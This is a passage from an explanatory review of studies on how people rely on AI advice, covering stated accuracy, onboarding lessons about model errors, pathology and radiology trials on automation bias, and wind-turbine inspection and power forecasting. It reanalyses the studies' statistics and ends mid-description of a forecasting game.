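Cabrera and colleagues argue that the gap between the stated 90% and the actual 73% can't have affected the comparison between conditions, because it was the same in each. But people with descriptions had an explanation for the errors they noticed, while people with the plain AI had reason to conclude that the 90% was false. The descriptions may therefore have increased reliance on the AI in the general cases partly by reducing a doubt that an accurate figure would not have caused.

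An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), measured how often people changed their predictions to match a model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with what they observed. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that both stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow a model more than its confidence did.

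In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained a system's accuracy through familiar analogies. The analogies could make the accuracy figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or better decisions.

An overall accuracy rate can still be useful if it shows that an AI is worse than people assume. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and the researchers told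 about half the participants how many.

| AI's accuracy | Participants told? | Right at first | Switched to the AI | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

When people weren't told the AI's accuracy rate, they switched to its answer about equally often whether it was good or bad. They expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five. Telling people the rate reduced switching with the two weaker AIs but made no difference with the AI that was right 60% of the time, which was as accurate as people had assumed.

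The effect on accuracy is less clear. With the 20% AI, people who knew how poor it was and people who didn't both finished at about 25%. Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise that the AI significantly reduced accuracy only in the uninformed group, but that group fell further because it had started higher. The difference arose before anyone saw the AI, so it was probably luck. People with more correct guesses also have more to lose by switching. With the 40% AI, informed participants did finish significantly higher than uninformed ones, although neither group's accuracy changed significantly from its starting point.

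If the AI's choice has a 20% chance of being right, the other two contestants share the remaining 80%, so choosing between them at random would be right 40% of the time. Participants in this experiment could not use that information, because they could only keep their first guess or take the AI's. Someone whose first guess matched the AI's could not switch to another contestant.

### Finding the failures automatically and teaching them in advance

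Cabrera and colleagues chose their weak groups by hand. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search and taught people the results before they started work. One of their tasks was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The method has four steps:

1. People classify photographs alone and with the AI, which shows how accurate they are and when they already rely on it.
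2. A program represents each photograph as a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar lists. It then searches for regions of similar scenes in which people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habit, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it.
3. A language model describes each region in words. The program looks for photographs that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description to fit them. One description began as highways at night in various weather and ended as clear, uncongested highways at night.
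4. In a short lesson on each region, the user classifies an example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the description, some similar photographs and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues' search in step 2 takes account of what people already do. Suppose an AI classifies 60% of photographs of highways at night correctly, and people working alone get 80% right. If people already ignore the AI on these photographs, a lesson about this weakness won't help them. If they follow it, the lesson could raise their accuracy on these photographs by 20 points. A list of the AI's weakest groups would include the photographs in both cases.

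The researchers tested lessons and on-screen recommendations, separately and together, on the traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The AI for the exam questions was GPT-3.5, a language model that developers have since replaced.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
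| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons beforehand | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the lessons on traffic lights significantly improved results compared with using the AI without lessons, by 5.4 points. People who had taken them were also faster, spending 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. Even participants without lessons had seen an introduction to the AI that listed kinds of case on which its accuracy was unusual, so the gain came on top of a simple form of behaviour description.

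It's less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples with feedback but no descriptions, and its examples came from an older method of finding regions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this group's improvement was not significant, but it scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points below the people who had full lessons. That difference is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points.

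The results for the on-screen recommendations seem to conflict with those from Cabrera and colleagues' bird task, where a message at the moment of decision did help. The messages may explain the difference. The woodpecker warning was correct by design and covered two species that people could tell apart. One of the automatic warnings for the exam questions was neither simple nor actionable, since it covered "various questions on different topics", including algebra, biology and public relations. Mozannar and colleagues also attribute the exam-question results to the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI, and to the AI's convincing explanations.

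### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on exam questions. They first asked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, and proposed two measures for any group of cases. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They treated a ratio of 0.5, meaning one answer in three is wrong, as high enough to teach.

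Such groups did exist, but their number and their share of the errors varied greatly between models. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups, which together covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. By comparison, Cabrera and colleagues' simulated AI was unusually easy to warn people about. It made 8 errors in 30 cases, and descriptions of its two weak groups covered 7 of them (88%). Warnings will help much less when a model's errors are scattered.

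Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find patterns they already knew about. Mozannar and colleagues' method did not average above 3.25 for any model, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions that score 3 often omit something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages up to about 4.5. The original lessons may therefore have taught people poor descriptions.

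Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the lessons with the original questions and descriptions. Before and after the lessons, 20 participants said whether they would use the AI for each question, instead of answering it. They anticipated the AI's failures significantly better after the lessons, and 18 of the 20 improved. However, the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because paid online workers had given too many careless or confused answers in a pilot.

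Success fell sharply on some topics, which the average doesn't show. On questions about global facts, it rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and on machine learning from 50% to 8%. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. The warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by appearing only on the cases they described. People who learn the rules in advance have to recognise those cases without help.

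People who correctly predict that the AI will fail may still not know the right answer. Someone may know that the AI is weak at statistics but be no better at it herself. Stringham and colleagues use this to explain how lessons could succeed without changing people's accuracy with the AI, but they leave open what such a person should do. In a workplace, she could pass the case to someone who can answer it. If neither the AI nor an inspector can judge a wet photograph, the inspector could take another one or ask a colleague to open the bearing.

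## Measuring reliance in a trial: pathologists and liver cancer

To measure how much people rely on an algorithm, researchers need an experiment that compares people's decisions with and without its help. Records of everyday work can't show this. If a hospital's pathologists agree with a model on 90% of slides, they may be copying it, or they may have reached the same diagnoses by themselves.

### Designing the trial

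A trial that can reveal reliance should follow five rules:

1. Measure how people do without the algorithm. This baseline shows which errors they would have made anyway.
2. Use either a crossover or separate groups. In a crossover, everyone judges every case twice, once with the algorithm and once without, and half of the participants start each way. With separate groups, each person works under only one condition.
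3. Decide in advance what share of the advice will be wrong.
4. Where possible, record each person's own judgement before the advice appears.
5. Report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

A crossover needs fewer people because it compares each person with herself, so differences in skill matter less. Its weakness is that participants may recognise a case the second time, or apply something they learned from the algorithm in the first session. A gap of a few weeks makes them less likely to recognise cases but doesn't reduce the effect of what they learned.

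The third rule is necessary because a good algorithm makes too few errors to study. A model that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice on only 4 of 80 slides. Researchers can add cases that the model gets wrong, or replace some of its answers with wrong ones. Replacing answers on randomly chosen cases is better, because the cases a model gets wrong by itself are often hard for people too.

The overall result then depends on an error rate that the researchers chose. To predict the effect in practice, they can combine the separate results:

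change in accuracy = (share of right advice × gain when right) − (share of wrong advice × loss when wrong)

Suppose right advice raises accuracy by 8 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If 10% of the advice is wrong, the algorithm raises accuracy by 4.2 points. If 30% is wrong, it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. The calculation assumes that people respond to each piece of advice the same way at both error rates, but people who notice more errors may rely on the algorithm less.

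Recording a judgement just before the advice appears shows which decisions changed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that tested whether this also makes people stick to their first answer. People predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation, and the other saw it straight away. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups.

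### The liver cancer experiment

Kiani and colleagues studied the two most common cancers that start in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction affects treatment because surgeons often offer a liver transplant for hepatocellular carcinoma but usually not for cholangiocarcinoma. The 11 pathologists all worked at Stanford. Three specialised in the digestive system and liver, three specialised in other areas, and three were trainees. The other two each had one year of independent practice and did not fit any of these groups.

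Each pathologist diagnosed the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had the model's help with half of the slides in the first session and with the other half in the second. For each assisted slide, they had to upload at least one patch and look at the model's probabilities and heatmap before giving a diagnosis. A liver specialist had confirmed the true diagnoses using other stains, reports and test results that the participants didn't see.

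| Group | Readings per condition | Correct without the model | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive and liver specialists | 240 | 227 (95%) | 231 (96%) |
| Other specialists | 240 | 202 (84%) | 209 (87%) |
| Trainees | 240 | 206 (86%) | 215 (90%) |
| The other two | 160 | 155 (97%) | 149 (93%) |
| All 11 | 880 | 790 (89.8%) | 804 (91.4%) |

The overall gain of 14 diagnoses was not statistically significant (p = 0.184), and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about four. A crossover was a good choice because, as the table shows, the groups differed by up to 13 points before anyone had help. In a trial with separate groups of five or six pathologists, a difference in skill could easily have looked like an effect of the model.

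### When the model was right and when it was wrong

As in the chest X-ray experiment, the model helped on some cases and hurt on others, and the average effect was small. Kiani and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct diagnosis with the model's help divided by the odds without it. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9.

When the model was right, its help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.8). For the pathologist with odds of 9, this gives odds of about 39, or 97% accuracy. When the model was wrong, its help multiplied the odds by 0.25 (0.13 to 0.51). This lowers the same pathologist's odds to 2.3, but accuracy falls only from 90% to 69%.

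Right advice multiplied a pathologist's odds of being correct by about 4, and wrong advice divided them by about 4. But wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, because a pathologist who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. The model raised average accuracy slightly only because its advice was usually right.

The article gives the results for each tumour grade as percentages, which correspond to the counts below. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest to classify because their cells look least like the tissue they came from.

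| Slides | Without the model | With the model, when it was right | With the model, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 706 of 770 (92%) | 654 of 666 (98%) | 68 of 104 (65%) |
| Grade 3 | 84 of 110 (76%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| All | 790 of 880 (90%) | 725 of 741 (98%) | 79 of 139 (57%) |

From the odds ratios, we can roughly estimate that the same pathologists, working without help on the same slides, would have correctly diagnosed about 680 of the 741 cases where the model was right and 110 to 115 of the 139 where it was wrong. The model's help therefore led to about 45 to 50 more correct diagnoses in the first group and about 30 to 35 fewer in the second. About one in six of the model's predictions were wrong. On these estimates, its help would have made the pathologists less accurate overall if that share had been more than about one in five.

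With the model's help, pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 60 of the 139 readings, or 43%. By these estimates, they would have made about 25 of those 60 errors without any advice, so the 43% figure, which ignores this baseline, overstates how often they gave in to wrong advice.

### Did pathologists rely on the model more for hard slides?

Kiani and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have relied more on the model for difficult cases. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 45 points lower than without assistance on grade 3 slides, compared with 27 points lower on the easier slides.

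The difference mostly disappears when the effects are measured in odds. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 7 times lower with wrong advice on grade 3 slides and 6 times lower on the others, and 5.5 and 4.9 times higher with right advice. A pathologist who gives advice the same weight on every slide will change her mind more often on hard slides, because she is less sure of her own diagnosis. The results are therefore at most weak evidence that pathologists trusted the model more when the slide was hard.

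The comparison by grade also uses different sets of slides. The unassisted figures cover all the slides of a grade, while the figures for wrong advice cover only the slides on which the model failed, which may have been harder for the pathologists too. The odds ratios of 4.3 and 0.25 avoid this problem because they compare readings of the same slides.

All the gain came from the easier slides. With the model's help, pathologists got 722 of the 770 easier readings right, 16 more than without it. On grade 3 slides they got 82 of 110 right, 2 fewer than without it. The model was right in only 68% of the grade 3 readings, compared with 86% of the others, so it was less accurate on the slides where the pathologists most needed help. There were only ten grade 3 slides, and a different ten might have given a different result.

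### Checking the article's other claims

According to the article's abstract, the model's help significantly improved the accuracy of nine pathologists (odds ratio 1.50, p = 0.045). This analysis excludes the two pathologists who didn't fit the experience groups. They were the most accurate without help and the only group that did worse with it, falling from 155 to 149 correct diagnoses out of 160. Leaving them out raises the gain from 14 more correct diagnoses in 880 readings to 20 more in 720.

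The researchers excluded the two pathologists because they wanted to study clearly defined levels of experience, not because of the pair's results. But without them, the p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the confidence interval (1.007 to 2.230) almost includes 1, which would mean no effect. *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues, preprint, November 2019) also omits this analysis and concludes that overall accuracy did not improve. The result for all 11 pathologists is the better guide to whether the model helped.

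The journal article also compares the model's 84% accuracy with 88% for pathologists working alone, and concludes that the two together outperformed either one. The 88% matches the unassisted accuracy of the nine pathologists (635 of 720 correct). Unassisted accuracy for all 11 was 89.8%, and the difference between that and their assisted accuracy could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish complementarity for the whole group.

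The main article, the preprint and its supplement contain no analysis of whether pathologists followed a probability of 95% more often than one of 55%. To compare right and wrong advice, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the patches a pathologist had uploaded from a slide and applied a threshold of 0.5. A wrong prediction at 51% therefore counts the same as one at 99%. Better calibration might have prevented the harm if most of it came from wrong predictions near 99%, but if most came from wrong predictions near 51%, the pathologists weren't using the probabilities well. Kiani and colleagues put the experiment's results and the uploaded patches online, which gives other researchers a starting point for this analysis.

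Even then, the effect of the probability would be hard to separate from that of the heatmap. Uyumazturk and colleagues explain that the heatmap was brighter when the model was more confident, so a confident error came with both a high probability and a brighter heatmap.

The pathologists also influenced the advice they received, because they chose which patches to upload. Two pathologists could therefore get different predictions for the same slide, and the researchers did not set the share of wrong advice in advance. The researchers suggest that the pathologists may have chosen patches less carefully when the diagnosis seemed obvious.

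Finally, half of the slides showed hepatocellular carcinoma and half showed cholangiocarcinoma, whereas these account for about 70% and 15% of liver cancers. As with the bearings at the newer site, a different mix changes what a probability means. If a 60% probability of cholangiocarcinoma is calibrated for an even mix, the correct figure at a ratio of 15 to 70 is only 24%, provided each cancer's slides look the same as in the experiment. A pathologist who accepted the 60% would lean towards the less likely cancer. In practice, pathologists would also have the patient's history and further tests. Some patients also have tumours that combine both cancers, which the experiment excluded.

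### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The harm from wrong advice doesn't by itself show that the pathologists followed the model too often. Guo and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much accuracy people lose by following an algorithm too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases.

They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the algorithm:

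γ = P(final decision = algorithm's answer | algorithm's answer ≠ person's own answer)

Cases on which the two agree don't count, because nobody can tell which of them the final decision followed. The framework then compares a person's score with three others:

- the baseline, which is the better of always keeping one's own answer and always following the algorithm
- the benchmark, which is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information
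- the best expected score for someone who chooses just as well but has to follow the algorithm as often as the person actually did

For example, suppose a pathologist and a model disagree on 100 slides, each with two possible diagnoses. The model shows high confidence on 60 slides and is right on 48 of those. It shows low confidence on the other 40 and is right on 12 of those. The pathologist follows the model on 50 of the high-confidence slides and 30 of the low-confidence ones. Within each group, she has no other information to help her choose when to follow it.

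| Way of deciding | Expected correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keep her own diagnosis | 40 |
| Always follow the model (the baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the model only when its confidence is high (the benchmark) | 76 |
| Follow it on 80 slides, chosen as well as possible | 68 |
| What she does | 58 |

The best reliance level is 60% and hers is 80%. She loses 8 correct diagnoses (76 − 68) by following the model too often, which is the reliance loss. She loses another 10 (68 − 58) by following it on the wrong slides. Guo and colleagues call this second loss the discrimination loss, where discrimination means the person's ability to tell cases apart, not the algorithm's. They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 16, so that results from different experiments share one scale. Her losses are then 0.50 and 0.63.

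The pathologist would do better to learn what low confidence means than simply to follow the model less. She accepted 31 of its 40 wrong answers, so a researcher who only counted outcomes might decide that she trusts it too much and train her to follow it less. But if she followed it on 60 of the 100 slides, picked at random, she would get only 52 of the 100 right, even though 60% is the ideal reliance level.

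Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

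A second reanalysis looked at a trial in which Lai and Tan tested several ways of helping people detect fake hotel reviews. No display could have produced much complementarity, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect choices between their own answers and the AI's would hardly have beaten always following the AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a pilot study to estimate the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

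The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with slides and texts. Treating each case as its own category builds the right answer into the calculation, which brings back the hindsight the framework is meant to remove. Guo and colleagues used this calculation as an upper limit for their main results. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower limit, and say that this confirmed their conclusions.

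In the liver experiment, the baseline is the 790 correct diagnoses the pathologists made alone, because the model would have got only 741 right. With assistance they got 804 right, just above the baseline. Dividing the remaining loss into its two parts would require comparing each pathologist's unassisted diagnosis, the model's prediction and the assisted diagnosis for every slide. The crossover provided all three, but a pathologist may change her mind about a slide between sessions for reasons unrelated to the model, so some of the apparent reliance would be inconsistency.

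### Throat biopsies with a confidence percentage

A French crossover trial repeated much of the liver experiment but added a warning when the model's confidence was low. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to sort 115 biopsy slides, mostly from the larynx, into four categories, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. They read every slide with and without a model, at least two weeks apart. The screen showed the model's answer, its confidence as a percentage and as "high" or "low", and a heatmap.

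The percentage was the difference between the model's two highest probabilities, not the probability that the answer was right. Probabilities of 55% and 40%, for example, would give a confidence of 15%. A pathologist who read this as a 15% chance of being right would distrust the answer far too much.

The model's help raised the share of invasive cancers that pathologists detected from 83% to 89%. They missed 54 of 312 without the model and 35 with it. The model had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings. These 19 readings involved only six slides, all with low confidence, and in 5 of the readings the same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone.

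The researchers conclude that less experienced pathologists ignored the model's low confidence, but five readings are very little evidence. The six slides produced 48 assisted readings, and in 29 of them the pathologist found the cancer that the model had missed.

The results for all slides suggest that pathologists took some account of the model's confidence. When confidence was high, their agreement with the reference diagnoses rose from 0.73 without the model to 0.81 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When confidence was low, average agreement hardly changed (0.52 without the model and 0.53 with it), although some pathologists may have gained from the advice while others lost. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low confidence but have not yet tested it.

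The pathologists also sometimes rejected the model's right answers. They disagreed with the model in 32% of assisted readings, but corrected an error in only about 30% of those. In the rest, they either rejected a right answer or replaced one wrong answer with another. Many of the rejected right answers concerned the distinction between normal tissue and mild abnormalities, which the researchers describe as very subjective and of little clinical importance.

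### Breast cancer risks for trainee radiologists

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors more tightly. Their participants were 20 trainee radiologists, ten at an early stage and ten advanced, who read written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a sentence interpreting it. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each trainee saw only one version of a case, and half of the estimates across the experiment were wrong.

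| Correct choice of what to do next | Suitable risk shown | Wrong risk shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced trainees, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Early-stage trainees, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced trainees, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The early-stage trainees did much worse with wrong estimates, while the advanced trainees' performance hardly changed. But nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so the 32-point difference for early-stage trainees combines the benefit of suitable estimates with the harm from wrong ones. If these trainees would have been right 60% of the time without estimates, suitable estimates raised their accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15. If they would have been right 75% of the time, almost the whole difference comes from the harm done by wrong estimates.

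The trial also shows why it is useful to ask people what they would do as well as what they think the diagnosis is. Trainees gave each case a score on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, and then chose between options such as a biopsy and routine screening. When given wrong estimates, they put 93 of 150 cases in the right BI-RADS group. In 18 of those 93, they still chose the action that fitted the wrong estimate, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

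A real tool would probably give far fewer wrong estimates, and doctors would look at images instead of reading descriptions. The cases were also fictional, so the "right" answers were the opinion of two radiologists who had helped write the cases.

### Does experience protect doctors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. It can lead doctors to act on a false alarm or to miss something because the computer didn't flag it. The worst errors in the throat trial were misses of this kind. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) examined false alarms, with nine radiologists who read 20 brain scans twice, with and without an AI's marks. On the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without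 the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Readers who no longer called a scan unremarkable may also have been less sure that it was normal, without diagnosing an aneurysm.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded people's interpretations of X-rays before and after they saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no verdict. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students when it was wrong.

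Experience protected radiologists less in a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) calls this experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The 27 radiologists saw suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

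| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Like the breast cancer trial, this comparison combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists trust the tool more than they would have if errors had appeared from the beginning.

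Wrong advice does harm across different kinds of images and displays, but the harm ranges from undetectable to tens of percentage points. It is usually greater for less experienced doctors, although in the liver experiment it occurred at every level of experience, and in the skin-lesion experiment wrong probabilities misled even experts. Experience probably protects doctors mainly where it makes them more accurate, since a doctor with strong evidence of her own has less reason to follow the advice. None of these trials measured whether experienced doctors were also better at recognising the model's errors after accounting for their greater accuracy.

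Showing people the algorithm's probability has not solved the problem. The throat trial gives some sign that pathologists rely less on low-confidence answers, but the early-stage trainees followed many risk estimates that were badly wrong.

All of these were reading experiments, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Boppana, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) still describe Kiani and colleagues' experiment as the most clinically informative one on AI in liver pathology. They report that few pathology studies have followed doctors in practice to see how they respond to a model's confidence, or when they ask a colleague for a second opinion.

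## Energy: wind-turbine inspectors and users of power forecasts

Real inspectors do the job of the bearing inspector in the examples so far. A wind turbine's shaft and gearbox turn on bearings that carry heavy loads. The bearings' rollers are out of sight, so inspectors need an endoscope to see them. Evident, which sells these cameras, says the load on the shaft can reach 100 tons and warns that a failed bearing can damage other parts and stop the turbine.

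Windtech International's *Onyx InSight to replace generator main bearing for wind farm* reports that a service engineer noticed an abnormal sound and vibration in a turbine in South Korea. A monitoring company, Onyx InSight, inspected the turbine and recommended stopping it and replacing a main bearing to avoid a potentially catastrophic failure. If the bearing had been in good condition, the same advice would have stopped a working turbine unnecessarily.

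Stammler, Jamil and colleagues (2026) note in *AI enhanced fault indicators vs. classical bearing monitoring* that commercial methods of monitoring a turbine's drivetrain still need a lot of human supervision and interpretation.

### False alarms when most bearings are sound

When damage is rare, an inspection is worth little without high specificity. Suppose 50 of a fleet's 1,000 bearings are damaged, and an inspector correctly clears 70% of the sound ones. She raises 285 false alarms, so even if she finds every damaged bearing, only 15% of those she flags need work. At the earlier invented cost of €10,000 per needless visit, her false alarms cost €2.85 million. Missing all 50 faults, at €40,000 each, would cost €2.0 million, so the operator would lose less by cancelling the inspections.

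### What assistance changed

The experiment in *AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems* used 2,301 images, about 17 for each of the 138 turbines. The algorithm's assistance significantly improved the 54 inspectors' specificity and time efficiency compared with when they worked alone.

| Inspectors | Improvement in specificity | Improvement in time efficiency |
|---|---|---|
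| Generalists | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| Specialists | 4.7% | 6.4% |

Both groups found the assistance useful and wanted to use it again. Their cognitive load (the mental effort the task required) did not change significantly.

*On the Effects of Image-based Algorithmic Suggestions to Bearing Fault Inspectors* (Shin, 2019) appears to describe the same experiment, with 34 generalists and 20 specialists. There was no statistically significant difference in performance between generalists with the algorithm and specialists without it. Equal performance would matter to operators, because general maintenance engineers with little experience of diagnosing faults increasingly do these inspections. But a comparison of 34 people with 20 could easily miss a real difference. Cognitive load fell for generalists and rose slightly for specialists, which may explain why the overall change was not significant.

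Shin, Han and Rhee don't specify in their abstract whether the 24.6% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. For an inspector who starts at 70%, a relative gain would raise specificity to 87% and cut her false alarms in the fleet of 1,000 bearings from 285 to 121. A gain in points would raise it to 95% and cut them to 51. On either reading, the generalists' average specificity without help can't have been much above 80%, since the gain would otherwise have taken it past 100%. They must therefore have wrongly flagged about a fifth of the fault-free images or more. By the same reasoning, the specialists' average can't have been much above 95%.

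The 25.3% figure for "time efficiency" is also ambiguous. It could mean that inspectors spent 25.3% less time on each image, which would let them get through 34% more images an hour, or that they got through 25.3% more images an hour, which would mean spending only 20% less time on each.

The abstract has no result for sensitivity. Inspectors may have caught nearly every fault without help, or the change may have been too small to detect. Sensitivity may also have fallen, because people can raise specificity by calling fewer bearings faulty.

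How much a fall in sensitivity would matter depends on how common damage is. With 50 damaged bearings in 1,000, cutting false alarms from 285 to 121 saves €1.64 million, as much as 41 additional missed faults would cost. If 500 of the 1,000 were damaged, the same improvement in specificity would prevent only 86 false alarms, and missing 22 more of the 500 faults would cancel the saving. A missed fault can also cost far more than €40,000. At €400,000 each, about four more misses would cancel the €1.64 million saved with 50 damaged bearings.

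It is also unclear whether the experiment tested how people use probabilities. "AI-assistance" could mean a percentage, a label or a mark on the image, and neither the article's abstract nor the thesis abstract specifies which. Shin's phrase "algorithmic suggestions" fits a suggested label, but a label can come with a percentage. The results are therefore evidence about help from an algorithm in general.

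One of the researchers, Won Shin, also had a commercial connection to the subject. *AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems* lists Shin's affiliation as ONYX InSight, the monitoring company in the South Korean case.

### Copying would produce the same pattern

The generalists gained most from the algorithm, but that doesn't show they used it well, because copying it could have produced almost the same gains. Suppose the algorithm correctly clears 90% of sound bearings, while specialists working alone clear 86% and generalists working alone clear 72%. If everyone copied the algorithm without looking at the images, everyone would score 90%. The generalists would improve by 25% and the specialists by 4.7%, almost exactly the gains in the experiment. The generalists would also end up close to the specialists' unaided level.

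These three accuracy figures are invented, so they aren't evidence that anyone copied. But the example shows that the size of the gains can't establish whether people relied on the algorithm appropriately. The time savings can't establish it either, because copying is also quick.

Shin found that generalists and specialists made different types of mistakes, and that the algorithm helped each group where that group was weak. People may have combined their strengths with the algorithm's, but copying its answers would have a similar effect, because copying replaces people's own mistakes with the algorithm's.

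Comparing the assisted inspectors with the algorithm alone would be more informative. If assisted specialists were more accurate than the algorithm, they must have overruled some of its errors. Separating the cases where the algorithm was right from those where it was wrong, as Kiani and colleagues did for liver cancer, would show what happened to the generalists. The abstracts include neither analysis.

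A generalist with no other evidence can reasonably copy an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. But if a new camera makes the algorithm less accurate, an inspector who copies it won't notice, and the operator won't have the independent check it thought it was paying for.

### Forecasts for selling wind power

Wind farms also receive probabilistic weather forecasts. A company that sells a farm's electricity in advance must estimate how much the turbines will produce. A deterministic forecast gives one wind speed and one power output for each hour. An ensemble consists of many forecasts made with different models or slightly different starting conditions. If 30 of 75 forecasts predict an event, the estimated probability is 40%. This probability needs to be checked for calibration, just as an image classifier's does.

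IEA Wind (2021), an international research programme, dates probabilistic forecasts of renewable power to about 2005 and reports that few users had adopted them. In *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022) say this is because power-system software accepts only single values and many operators don't know how to use uncertainty in a decision. To study the second problem and give people practice, the researchers built a game about selling power from an offshore wind farm.

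The game is about storms, when the wind can become too strong for turbines to keep generating. They usually stop at around 25 metres per second, but the limit varies between about 21 and 27, partly because turbines react to gusts as well as to the average wind. The farm's output drops from full power to nothing when the wind passes the limit, so a small error in the wind forecast can cause a very large error in the power forecast.

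For each case, players saw deterministic forecasts of wind speed and power and chose whether to sell 100% or 50% of the farm's generating power. They then saw an ensemble forecast and confirmed or changed their choice. All the forecasts came from real situations. Möhrlen and colleagues report that 120 people completed 20 cases, although IEA Wind (2022) gives the number of cases as 12. Players gained or lost the following amounts in an invented currency:

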